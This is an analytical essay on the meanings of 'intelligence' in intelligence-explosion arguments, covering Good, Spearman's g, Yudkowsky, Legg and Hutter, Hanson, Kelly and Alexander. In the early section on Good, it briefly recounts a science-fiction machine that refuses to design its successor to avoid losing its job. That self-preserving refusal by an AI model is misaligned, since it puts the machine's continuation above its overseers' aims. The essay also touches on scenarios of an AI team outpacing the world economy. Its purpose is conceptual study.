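# What "intelligence" means in Singularity arguments: general cognitive capacity or book learning

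## The argument and three meanings of its key word

The technological Singularity here means a period of radical change that some writers expect artificial intelligence to bring. They expect it because of recursive self-improvement, a feedback process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems carry out the next round. If the rounds speed up until machines far surpass humans, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

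How plausible the Singularity argument is depends a good deal on what "intelligence" means. People use the word for whatever lets humans learn so much more than other animals, for differences between people on mental tests, and for the knowledge and academic skill that schools teach. An argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, suggested in 1951 that once machines had a method of thinking, they would soon outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists that remark among the forerunners of the idea of an intelligence explosion, and credits the first description of one to a 1959 paper by the British statistician Irving John Good. Later writers quote the 1965 version.

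Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

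Good answered two objections. One came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. The other came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people already have an easier way to make human brains. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He wrote, without deriving the figure, that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

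The argument is very short, and it is short because the definition does so much of the work. Good put *all* intellectual activities into it, so the design of machines comes in automatically. Suppose instead that "ultraintelligent" meant "better than anyone at examinations". A machine of that kind might know every textbook on computer design, but no textbook contains the design of a computer better than any yet built, and the step from "surpasses us" to "designs its own successor" would need a separate defence. (Whether an explosion follows even on Good's broad definition is a further question.)

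Good's other remarks make it fairly clear that by intelligence he did not mean a store of facts. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that machines of the early 1960s could already hold that many without much difficulty. But they lacked the human ability to recall the right thing at the right moment, and he added that the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory. He mentioned in passing that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, and he connected this with the statistical problem of estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. He also expected the machine to learn from experience, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child.

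Good's proposal for chess programs relies on the same distinction. In ordinary chess, a program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which Good called "a hollow victory". So he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and Black's pieces mirroring White's. By his count, this gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions. A program could no longer profit from "mere parrot learning" of the openings, but the general principles of chess would stay the same.

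Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to popularise the word "Singularity", quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His comparison is between species, not between a brilliant person and a dull one.

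### The picture of the unworldly genius

Many people who hear the argument take "intelligence" to mean "booksmarts", as Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2007 essay. They picture the chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, or the college professor who could not survive outside academia. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had observed that a person's reaction in the first half-second after hearing the word "intelligence" often determines how that person reacts to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Anyone who starts from the picture of booksmarts will find the explosion hard to take seriously, because even a million such professors would have only the abilities of professors.

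Yudkowsky collected remarks he hears from people who picture intelligence as book learning, such as that success in a profession takes more than intelligence, or that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replies that charisma also resides in the brain and that it took intelligence to invent guns. For Yudkowsky, the proper archetype of intelligence is a human being, a member of a soft-bodied species that has no claws or venom but has reached the Moon.

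The writer reports his own conversations and did no survey, so his account is evidence that the confusion exists but not of how common it is. His answer about charisma, that it happens in the brain, doesn't show that it is part of intelligence, because hunger and bad temper happen there too. He needs to show that charisma draws on the same capacity for learning and planning that people use elsewhere, a psychological claim that could be partly false. His main point does not depend on that claim. Someone who means booksmarts by "intelligence" and someone who means the human capacity for inventing guns can argue about it without disagreeing about any fact.

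### General cognitive capacity

The broadest meaning is general cognitive capacity, the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains. Humans have far more of it than other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have no instinct for either, but they can study both and then design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

"General" here is a matter of degree. The claim is that humans can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees can, and that evolution did not equip them for each of those things separately. It doesn't require that humans learn everything equally easily or can solve every problem. People learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is the simpler task by any objective measure, and there are codes that no mind small enough to fit in the universe could break.

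Humans are better than other apes at learning both to sail a ship and to forge an anvil, though these skills must have looked unrelated to an ancient Greek, and a captain's knowledge was of little use to a smith. This suggests the hypothesis that the two skills share some mental work, such as arranging small steps into a long plan or correcting a movement while making it, which could explain why one capacity helps with both. Nobody has a full list of these shared components, and there may be one important one or a great many.

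### g and Spearman's school marks

Psychologists who study mental tests usually mean something different by "intelligence". They want to know why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called g. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it.

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, collected the marks of pupils at a preparatory school in several subjects, together with their ability to tell two musical tones apart and a ranking of their musical talent. He then worked out the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation at all. His results, before any correction for errors of measurement, were these:

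| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Take French and English, at 0.67. It is tempting to read this as 67%, as though one could predict 67% of the variation in French marks from the English marks. The right figure is the square of the correlation: 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.45, so the two sets of marks share about 45% of their variance. Spearman knew this, and wrote that one measures the influence of an element by the square of its correlation. ("English", incidentally, did not mean the study of English. It was his label for all the lessons that the school conducted in English, including history, geography and scripture.)

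Every number in the table is positive, and Spearman's explanation was that each score has two parts. One part reflects a common factor, g, and the other is specific to the subject. If we put all scores on the same scale, a pupil's result in subject *i* is

score in *i* = a(*i*) × g + specific part,

where a(*i*) states how strongly the subject depends on g. If the specific parts have nothing to do with g or with one another, the correlation between two subjects must equal a(*i*) × a(*j*). That gives us a test. Dividing the Classics row by the Mathematics row should produce the same ratio in every column, because the other subject's dependence on g cancels out. With French the ratio is 0.83/0.67, or 1.24. With English it is 1.22 and with music 1.24. Pitch spoils the pattern at 1.47, but for one school's marks the agreement is impressive.

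After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that the common factor correlated 0.92 with French and 0.90 with English. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between pupils that the factor accounts for, 84% in French and 81% in English. By this estimate, most of the difference between good and bad French pupils was not specific to French.

Spearman derived g from school marks, but he offered evidence that it is more than being good at school. He put the common factor's correlation with telling two tones apart, which hardly anyone learns from a book, at 0.94, and its correlation with common sense outside school at 0.98. These figures are unreliable because the samples were small, the figure for tones fell to 0.72 in a group he labelled "uncultured", and a couple of his corrected correlations came out slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.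 But the basic pattern of positive correlations is already in the raw table, before any correction.

Being able to calculate g does not establish what it is. Spearman believed it was more than a statistic and thought of it as "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*, but the calculation does not require that interpretation.

### Why a score for pigeons does not explain flight

General cognitive capacity and g are unfortunately both called "general intelligence", although they are used to answer different questions. Writers on AI safety have an analogy for this. Imagine nobody has yet built a heavier-than-air flying machine and you want to be the first. You could measure how fast many pigeons fly, how tightly they turn and how long they stay up, and you might well find that pigeons good at one of these tend to be good at the others. You could then extract a common factor,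 a "Fly-Q", and use it to predict how a given pigeon will do on a new test, but you still wouldn't know how to build an aeroplane.

However, correlations depend only on traits that vary. Healthy pigeons all have wings, so wings don't explain why one flies better than another, and the Fly-Q omits them completely. The factor might instead reflect age or parasites. Comparing pigeons with animals that cannot fly would reveal more about how flight works.

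The same goes for people. If all humans had exactly the same mental abilities, there would be no differences for a factor to summarise and so no g, but humans would still build rockets. There could also be a g without a single faculty behind it. *More Than "Just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival account of g, the mutualism model, in which separate mental processes strengthen one another as a child develops. Test scores then correlate, and g is only an index of the result.

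Spearman's g is some evidence that mental abilities have common ingredients, because the positive correlations in his table would be surprising if the abilities were entirely separate. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence.

Confusing the two leads to the familiar mistake of imagining a superhuman machine as a person with an IQ of 900. An IQ score shows where somebody stands among other people. Test-makers set the average at 100, and only about 3% of Americans score above 130. The usual scale has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a score of 900 would be more than fifty standard deviations above the average, and no population exists in which anyone could establish what such a score means. Vinge's rabbits and robins better illustrate what Singularity writers mean.

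### Fluid ability, crystallised ability and book learning

In the study of differences among people, a further distinction bears on book learning. In 1963 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided mental abilities into two broad kinds, fluid and crystallised. Fluid ability is reasoning on unfamiliar problems that draw little on stored knowledge. Crystallised ability is stored knowledge and practised skill, and the ability to apply them.

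A test item for fluid intelligence might show a grid with three rows. The top row has squares with one, two and three dots. The middle row has triangles with one, two and three dots. The bottom row has a circle with one dot, a circle with two dots and an empty space, where a circle with three dots belongs. To solve it, you need to be able to count to three and notice the rule, and further schooling hardly helps.

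An example of a crystallised item is "What does 'frugal' mean?" A person can answer at once if they have met the word, but otherwise thinking harder won't help, however able they are.

Book learning is the part of crystallised ability that people gain from schooling and reading, and that exams test. Crystallised ability also includes knowledge such as a carpenter's knowledge of timber, even if no school taught it.

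The data do not clearly show that fluid ability is the same thing as g and crystallised ability only a by-product. When researchers group tests into broad abilities, the fluid group is often statistically indistinguishable from g. But among single tests, as Sarraf and colleagues point out, those that draw on knowledge tend to be the most closely related to g, and vocabulary is consistently near the top. One explanation, which goes back to Cattell, is that people invest fluid ability in learning, so that a large vocabulary results from years of quick learning. The direct evidence for this is thin. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle tested it in 2004 and concluded that the answer "seems to be negative". Sarraf and colleagues propose that g has two different sources, and the dispute is still open.

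The vocabulary result is about people, who mostly learn words in similar ways over many years, so a question about "frugal" can reveal something about how well a person learns. It would reveal much less about somebody who had memorised the answers the night before, for the same reason that Good thought little of a stored opening trap.

### The statement of 1994

Psychologists have also distinguished intelligence from book learning. The best-known example is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a list of 25 conclusions that *The Wall Street Journal* published over the names of 52 academics. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, drafted it during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The list opens by defining intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things,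 reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. The signatories described it as a broad ability to make sense of one's surroundings and figure out what to do, not "merely book learning" or just a talent for academic work or taking tests.

This definition comes close to general cognitive capacity, and nothing in its wording confines it to differences among people. The next items, however, are that tests measure this intelligence well and that people's scores form a bell curve, and nearly everything after that concerns who has more intelligence and who has less. This does little harm for psychologists interested in school and work. A reader who wants to know what a machine would need to design its successor can use the definition, but most of the findings that follow it don't address that question.

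Gottfredson and the other signatories of the statement also defended *The Bell Curve*'s claims about race, including the claim that genes may account for part of the difference in average IQ between racial groups. Mainstream scientists now consider that view discredited. The word "mainstream" in the statement's title is also questionable. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign, and of the 100 who replied before the deadline, 48 declined, though only seven of those said it was because the statement did not represent the mainstream. Several others agreed with it but disliked its form or feared the consequences of signing. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who declined to sign, counted just ten measurement experts among the 52 signatories.

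The definition is useful for its clarity but has no special authority. Four of the researchers who declined to sign told Gottfredson they rejected the concept of general intelligence. John Carroll, who signed, reviewed the definitions in the academic literature a few years later and found no agreement among them.

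## Definitions offered by Singularity writers and their critics

Psychologists defined intelligence with people in mind, so applying their definitions to a machine takes some guesswork. It is unclear, for example, whether a chess program makes sense of its surroundings. Writers on the Singularity have therefore looked for definitions that mention no human trait and depend only on what an agent gets done. Critics answer that definitions this broad no longer describe any single property that a machine could have more of.

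Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, advised against settling too much by definition. He imagined early scientists who ask why fire is hot and are then asked exactly what they mean by "fire". If they answer "the release of phlogiston", they build a theory into the question, one we now know is false. It is safer to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. He was likewise willing to point at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns. Any more exact definition of intelligence would be part of his answer, and people could dispute it along with the rest.

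### Efficient cross-domain optimization

The definition he usually works with is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and each word in it excludes something.

Optimization power is how small a target an agent can hit among possible outcomes ranked by its own preferences. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a lot of it. It steered the board towards positions it counted as wins while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Its programmers could predict that it would win, but not which moves it would make. If they had known its moves in advance, they would have been at least as good at chess themselves. Natural selection also has optimization power, because it produces organisms far better at reproducing than anything a random string of DNA would build.

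"Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which has solved problems in many domains but far more slowly than human engineers. Yudkowsky suspects that engineers are faster because they can reason abstractly about a whole range of designs without trying them one at a time. However, he treats this as a hypothesis about humans, and the definition doesn't specify a mechanism.

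Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to put a number on optimization power. Count the outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm to base 2 with the sign reversed:

optimization power in bits = −log2(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

Suppose a driver has to visit ten customers and wants the shortest route. There are 3,628,800 orders in which to visit them. A route among the best 3,544 is in the best 1 of 1,024, which scores 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Each further bit halves the number of routes that qualify, so 11 bits would require one of the best 1,772. The very best route scores about 21.8 bits.

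An agent can also score bits by luck. A driver who picks a route at random each day will average 1.44 bits, and will score 10 or more on one day in 1,024. So a single good outcome is weak evidence of optimization power, and we need to see the agent succeed repeatedly.

The number is based only on rank, so a step from the second-best route to the best adds a whole bit even if it saves ten metres. It also depends on which outcomes we count as possible, and nobody has an agreed list for anything less clearly defined than a delivery round. Finally, we have to know what the agent prefers. A stone stays exactly where it is, and we give it no bits for this only because we don't believe it wants to be there.

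Yudkowsky himself wrote that the definition, which he invented for his work on machine intelligence in general, might not suit the question of whether an intelligence explosion will happen. There are few historical observations of how narrow a target anyone hit. We can see how fast an economy grew or how much better one generation of computer chips was than the last, but there is no simple way to convert these into bits.

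### Dividing by resources

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the definition in their survey paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Critics had complained that Singularity writers rely on a human-centred notion of intelligence. The definition avoids this complaint because it applies equally to a person, a company or a program. Muehlhauser and Salamon also hoped it would discourage readers from imagining the machine as a sort of person.

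On this definition, intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. If resources were ignored, wealth and brute force would count as intelligence. A billionaire or a country can usually get a bridge built, but that is little evidence of how well either thinks.

I would not take the division literally, one might say, and the driver shows why.

A driver who tries one random route gets 1.44 bits for one try. A driver who tries 1,024 random routes and keeps the best gets about 10.8 bits, or roughly 0.01 bits per try. Measured by bits per try, the first driver is more than a hundred times as intelligent, because blind search has steeply diminishing returns and each extra bit takes twice as many tries as the last. A better method is to give both drivers the same number of tries and compare results. A driver with a good method who gets 18 bits out of 1,024 tries has hit a target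 about 150 times smaller than blind search would have hit with the same effort.

Book learning enters this definition mainly as a resource. A driver who has studied the street map will find short routes faster, much as a chemist who has read the literature will waste fewer experiments. Passing exams is also a domain, but only one among many, and an agent that could do nothing else would fail the "cross-domain" condition as surely as Deep Blue does. What the definition leaves open is how to charge for knowledge. If we count the street map as part of the driver, studying makes the driver more intelligent. If we count it as equipment, the driver has merely become richer. (The AI researcher François Chollet built his own definition around this problem, and measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills given what it started with.)

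*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* lists an objection from Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later founded a company that studies the brain, that intelligence is largely a matter of experience and training. He argues that machines, like people, will have to train in particular fields, which takes time, so he expects that a rapid explosion will never happen. The reply given there is that intelligence, defined as optimization power, does not necessarily need experience or learning.

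That is correct about the definition but does little to rebut Hawkins. Deep Blue could work out chess moves from the rules, but a machine designing a better chip needs information about how silicon behaves, which it has to get from books or experiments. A different weakness in Hawkins's argument is that engineers can copy a trained program in minutes, whereas each new person has to be trained from the beginning. Training could still slow down the first machine in each field, and physical experiments could slow down all of them.

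### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and tried to state what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a formula:

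Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, treated as a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a school. E contains every environment a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

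K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments have a smaller K. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program length. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

A simplified example has only three environments. In the first, the agent chooses between two levers, one of which always gives a reward. In the second, it has to learn its way around a maze. The third is an exam on a fixed syllabus. In this example, the shortest programs that describe the environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, though real ones would be much longer. One agent, an exam specialist, has memorised the syllabus but learns nothing from experience, so it pulls levers at random and wanders aimlessly in the maze. Another, a generalist, learns quickly but has read little.

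| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Exam | 3 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The specialist scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.40. The generalist scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.70, well above the specialist despite the poor exam result.

The formula has no separate term for book learning, which can help only through the rewards it earns. An exam is one environment among many, and its weight is very low. Suppose an exam has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. Any program that marks it has to contain the answers, which takes about 1,000 bits, so the exam's weight is around 2^(−1000). Memorising all the answers would therefore add almost nothing to a person's score.

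The same discount applies to most things we care about. A computer factory full of particular people and machines, for example, also takes a very long program to describe. The simplest environments therefore dominate an agent's score. A high score shows that the agent is good at learning in general, which may well help it design computers but doesn't guarantee that it can. That claim needs a separate argument.

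The weights also depend on the programming language in which we measure the programs. If we choose a language in which the exam takes 1 bit and the levers take 3, the order reverses, with the specialist scoring 0.59 and the generalist 0.51. No language that programmers would naturally use is this peculiar, but such a language is mathematically possible. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unlucky choice of language, even the theoretically ideal agent can score near the bottom of the scale.

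Nobody can compute Υ exactly in any programming language. To establish K(μ), we would have to check that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published a workable approximation that uses randomly generated programs as environments and averages the rewards. It gives an estimate for simple agents in simple worlds, and even that takes a lot of computation.

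The formula has no term for resources either. An agent that spends a thousand years of computing on each move gets the same score as one that chooses the same moves in a second. That may be a reasonable simplification in a theory of what intelligence is, but it's a serious omission for anyone interested in an intelligence explosion, which is largely a matter of speed. Yudkowsky's definition is better on this point because it includes the word "efficient".

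A definition based on Kolmogorov complexity can also decide prematurely whether an intelligence explosion is possible. As Yudkowsky describes it, Mahoney's 2010 proposal counted a system as improving itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity rises while it is cut off from the outside. Under that condition, complexity can provably rise only as the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. Yudkowsky accepts the proof but thinks it is irrelevant to whether an explosion can happen. If a program rewrites its own code for a week and then solves a hard problem in biology, it makes no difference to the rest of us whether its complexity has risen.

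### Hanson and the theory of betterness

These definitions are too broad to mean book learning, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks their breadth also makes them empty. In "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post of June 2011, he imagined somebody who discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, this person is better than everyone else at business, politics and war, and can take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because there is no reason to think that one theory explains everything we call better. Hanson suspected that "intelligence", as Singularity writers use the word, means little more than being better at things, and that we are no more likely to find a grand theory of it than one of betterness.

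The parody has an obvious weakness. A better cup of tea and a better car have nothing in common except that we like them, so no single change could give us both. But the same human brain does all the things that Singularity writers attribute to intelligence, so it's reasonable to ask what in the brain makes this possible and whether engineers could build more of it.

Hanson answered this sort of reply by saying that theories of betterness can exist but probably won't add much power, which is a more careful claim than the parody suggests. He is happy to use the word "intelligence" and doesn't claim that it is meaningless. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book, he explains "smarter" as being better able to do a wide range of mental tasks with fixed resources, which is very nearly efficient cross-domain optimization.

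The disagreement is about what produces the ability. According to the same passage, people who expect a sudden explosion believe in a powerful, undiscovered set of innovations in AI architecture. They imagine that one small team could find it and then outdo the whole world economy at innovation (and at theft) within days to months. Hanson doubts that such a set exists. If skill at mental tasks comes from thousands of separate tools and tricks, an agent can be better at nearly everything, and deserve to be called more intelligent, even though there is no one thing to improve.

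Hanson is right about the definitions. "Efficient cross-domain optimization" describes an achievement, and we can't infer from it that the achievement has a single cause. Yudkowsky didn't claim that we could, and he kept his hypothesis about abstract reasoning separate. We need evidence about brains and machines to find out whether there is a common cause. If Hanson's picture is correct, an intelligence explosion would be slower but might still happen. Machines that were better than people at inventing each of the thousands of tricks would still speed up progress, though probably across the whole economy, without one team getting far ahead of the rest.

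### Kelly's missing dimension and Alexander's reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension. Minds combine many abilities in different proportions, he wrote, so they don't fit the ladder people picture, with mice near the bottom, then chimpanzees, dull humans, geniuses and finally superhuman machines. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which most people could not do. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

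Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, in effect replies to Kelly in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), though he was answering a tweet and does not mention Kelly. He argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his own grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, at wrestling, in a test of grip and so on. One word covers all this because these abilities usually go together. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win the boxing match and the other lift more. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, but Einstein was certainly more intelligent than a toddler.

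If each agent's abilities are scored as a list of numbers, an agent with the higher score for every ability is ahead however the abilities are weighted. When each agent scores higher on some abilities, which one is ahead depends on the weights. Kelly is right that a list of numbers is not a single number, but some lists can still be compared.

Squirrels are better than humans at some things, such as remembering where they buried acorns, and Alexander concedes that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either. He says only that a machine could be ahead of us in enough ways for the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to seem apt. Whether it is ahead in enough ways depends on how much weight each ability gets, and for most purposes no set of weights is correct. But the Singularity argument requires machines that are better than people at whatever goes into building better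 machines, so abilities can be weighted by their contribution to that work, which gives no weight to remembering acorns.

Kelly also argues from engineering trade-offs that a device that does everything will do each thing worse than a device built for it. This is often true when resources are fixed. But the machine in Good's argument competes with human engineers, so it doesn't have to beat the best possible specialist in each field. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a good camera, but it outdoes the pocket calculator and the mobile phone of 1985 at their own jobs.

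Alexander relies on correlations such as the one between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which he reports as 0.72. Grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76, only slightly higher, even though two hands look much more alike than reading and mathematics do. However, squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so nearly half of the variance in either score is not shared with the other.

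He also mentions an IQ test on which Kasparov scored 135. You could be surprised that the best chess player in the world was only in the top 1% or so, or that somebody who stood out for chess alone was in the top 1% at all. Alexander thinks both reactions are sound, and a rough calculation supports him. If chess skill follows a bell curve and Kasparov was the best of a hundred million players, he was about 5.6 standard deviations above their average. His IQ was 2.3 standard deviations above the average. That is what we would expect if chess skill and IQ had a correlation of about 0.4, which is well above zero and well below one. (One man's score can't establish a correlation, of course.)

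We can't tell from correlations between exam scores whether they reflect general capacity or book learning. Alexander himself lists better education among the reasons skills go together, since it puts some people ahead in everything schools teach, along with health, nutrition, age and genes. Schooling could account for most of the SAT correlation. To separate general capacity from book learning, we need cases where schooling is the same and capacity differs, or the reverse.

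Alexander illustrates the intelligence explosion with a box of steroids that has a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger, and this is a "strength explosion". He chose such a dull example to show that nothing mystical is involved, and he says it supports only the coherence of the idea, not its truth.

The box analogy also helps answer Kelly. Opening a lid takes grip, not running speed, so the first step of the explosion would work even if grip were unrelated to every other kind of strength. The next step depends on whether the steroids improve grip. If they only built up the legs, the person would run faster but still couldn't open the next, tighter lid. The argument therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single dimension, provided that each improvement feeds back into the abilities that produced it.

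Alexander thinks that small intelligence explosions have already happened. People became clever enough to invent writing, which made them more capable still by letting them record what they knew and teach one another. In this example, book learning is a product of general capacity that later generations use to become more capable. It may not have changed anyone's underlying ability to learn, and Alexander leaves open whether writing literally raised IQ. His other example, adding iodine to the diet, acted on the brain directly and raised the IQ of whole populations by a few points.

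### Whether g can serve AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could handle as wide a range of problems as people do. In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (2018), Davide Serpico and Marcello Frixione mostly rejected the idea of looking for whatever g measures and building it into a machine, which might seem natural if abilities are correlated in people. But they also thought AGI researchers Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel had been too hasty in dismissing any link between AGI and psychologists' g, because some AGI projects do try to copy the human mind and ought to know whether it contains a general mechanism.

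Their answer depends on distinguishing two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical factor that describes a population and, in their account, explains about 40% of the variance in test scores. Neurocognitive g would be a mechanism in each person's brain that makes them generally intelligent. Almost everyone accepts the positive correlations behind the statistical factor, but the mechanism is much disputed. Researchers have linked IQ to processing speed, working memory, brain size and other features, but many of these links are weak or have failed to replicate. The mutualism model explains the correlations without a general mechanism.

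Serpico and Frixione conclude that psychometric g might help people who want a machine to behave intelligently, however it works inside, and who could give it IQ tests along with other tests of behaviour. But g is a doubtful guide for people who want to reproduce the mechanism of human intelligence, since there may be no such mechanism.

The second conclusion seems sound, and it agrees with the lesson of the Fly-Q. The first is too optimistic. An hour of puzzles is informative about a person only because of the correlations Spearman found in people. We can't assume that they hold in a machine, whose abilities may be much more uneven. A pocket calculator would get full marks on the arithmetic questions, but that wouldn't show that it has a large vocabulary. Researchers would have to show that AI systems' abilities are also correlated before they could draw general conclusions about those systems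 from an IQ score.

Serpico and Frixione also warn that putting a general-purpose mechanism into a machine may be the wrong strategy, because human intelligence probably emerges from many separate processes. Alexander's history of AI counts against this advice. For years, he writes, respectable researchers treated "intelligence" as a mirage and expected progress to come from linguists and neuroscientists who would build expert knowledge into each program. OpenAI instead trained one very large network on a huge amount of text, and that worked better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that clever attempts to build in understanding tend to work less well than adding computing power and data.

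Both accounts could be largely right. A single learning procedure can produce many separate mechanisms, so the success of large networks doesn't show that the brain has the kind of general mechanism that Serpico and Frixione doubt. It does show that engineers can get a wide range of abilities from a general method without knowing what g is. But Alexander's recipe includes enormous amounts of training text, most of it written by people passing on what they knew, so his example leaves unclear how much of the result is general capacity and how much is book learning.

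## What self-improvement requires of intelligence

However we define intelligence, the Singularity argument has to get from one clever machine to a long series of ever cleverer ones. Good did this in a couple of sentences, but the step takes at least five premises:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
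3. Each new machine can design one that is better than itself, including at design.
4. The improvements do not shrink so fast that the series stalls.
5. Nothing stops the machines from doing what they are able to do.

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He asserted that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no argument that the improvements would stay as large from one machine to the next.

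If intelligence means general cognitive capacity, it is easy to accept that designing machines requires it, since humans design computers and chimpanzees don't. But a machine with more of this capacity than we have might still be unable to find the next improvement, just as humans have had theirs for a very long time without working out how to increase it.

If intelligence means g, the self-improvement argument is hard to state, because g compares people with one another and a machine has no place in the ranking. Even if engineers with higher g tend to design better computers, nothing in Spearman's method supports extending that trend beyond the highest-scoring person to a machine that would design better ones still.

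Book learning has the opposite problem. It is easy to imagine a machine that holds more recorded knowledge than anyone alive, but that knowledge doesn't include a design for the machine's successor, so a series in which each machine designs the next would end with the first.

### An explosion without general intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a version of the argument that does not need the word "intelligence". He began with the usual version, in which people first build a machine about as intelligent as they are, then one more intelligent than any human. That machine starts a series that ends with one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This version depends mostly on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent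 systems.

Whether repeated self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine is more intelligent than the one that built it.

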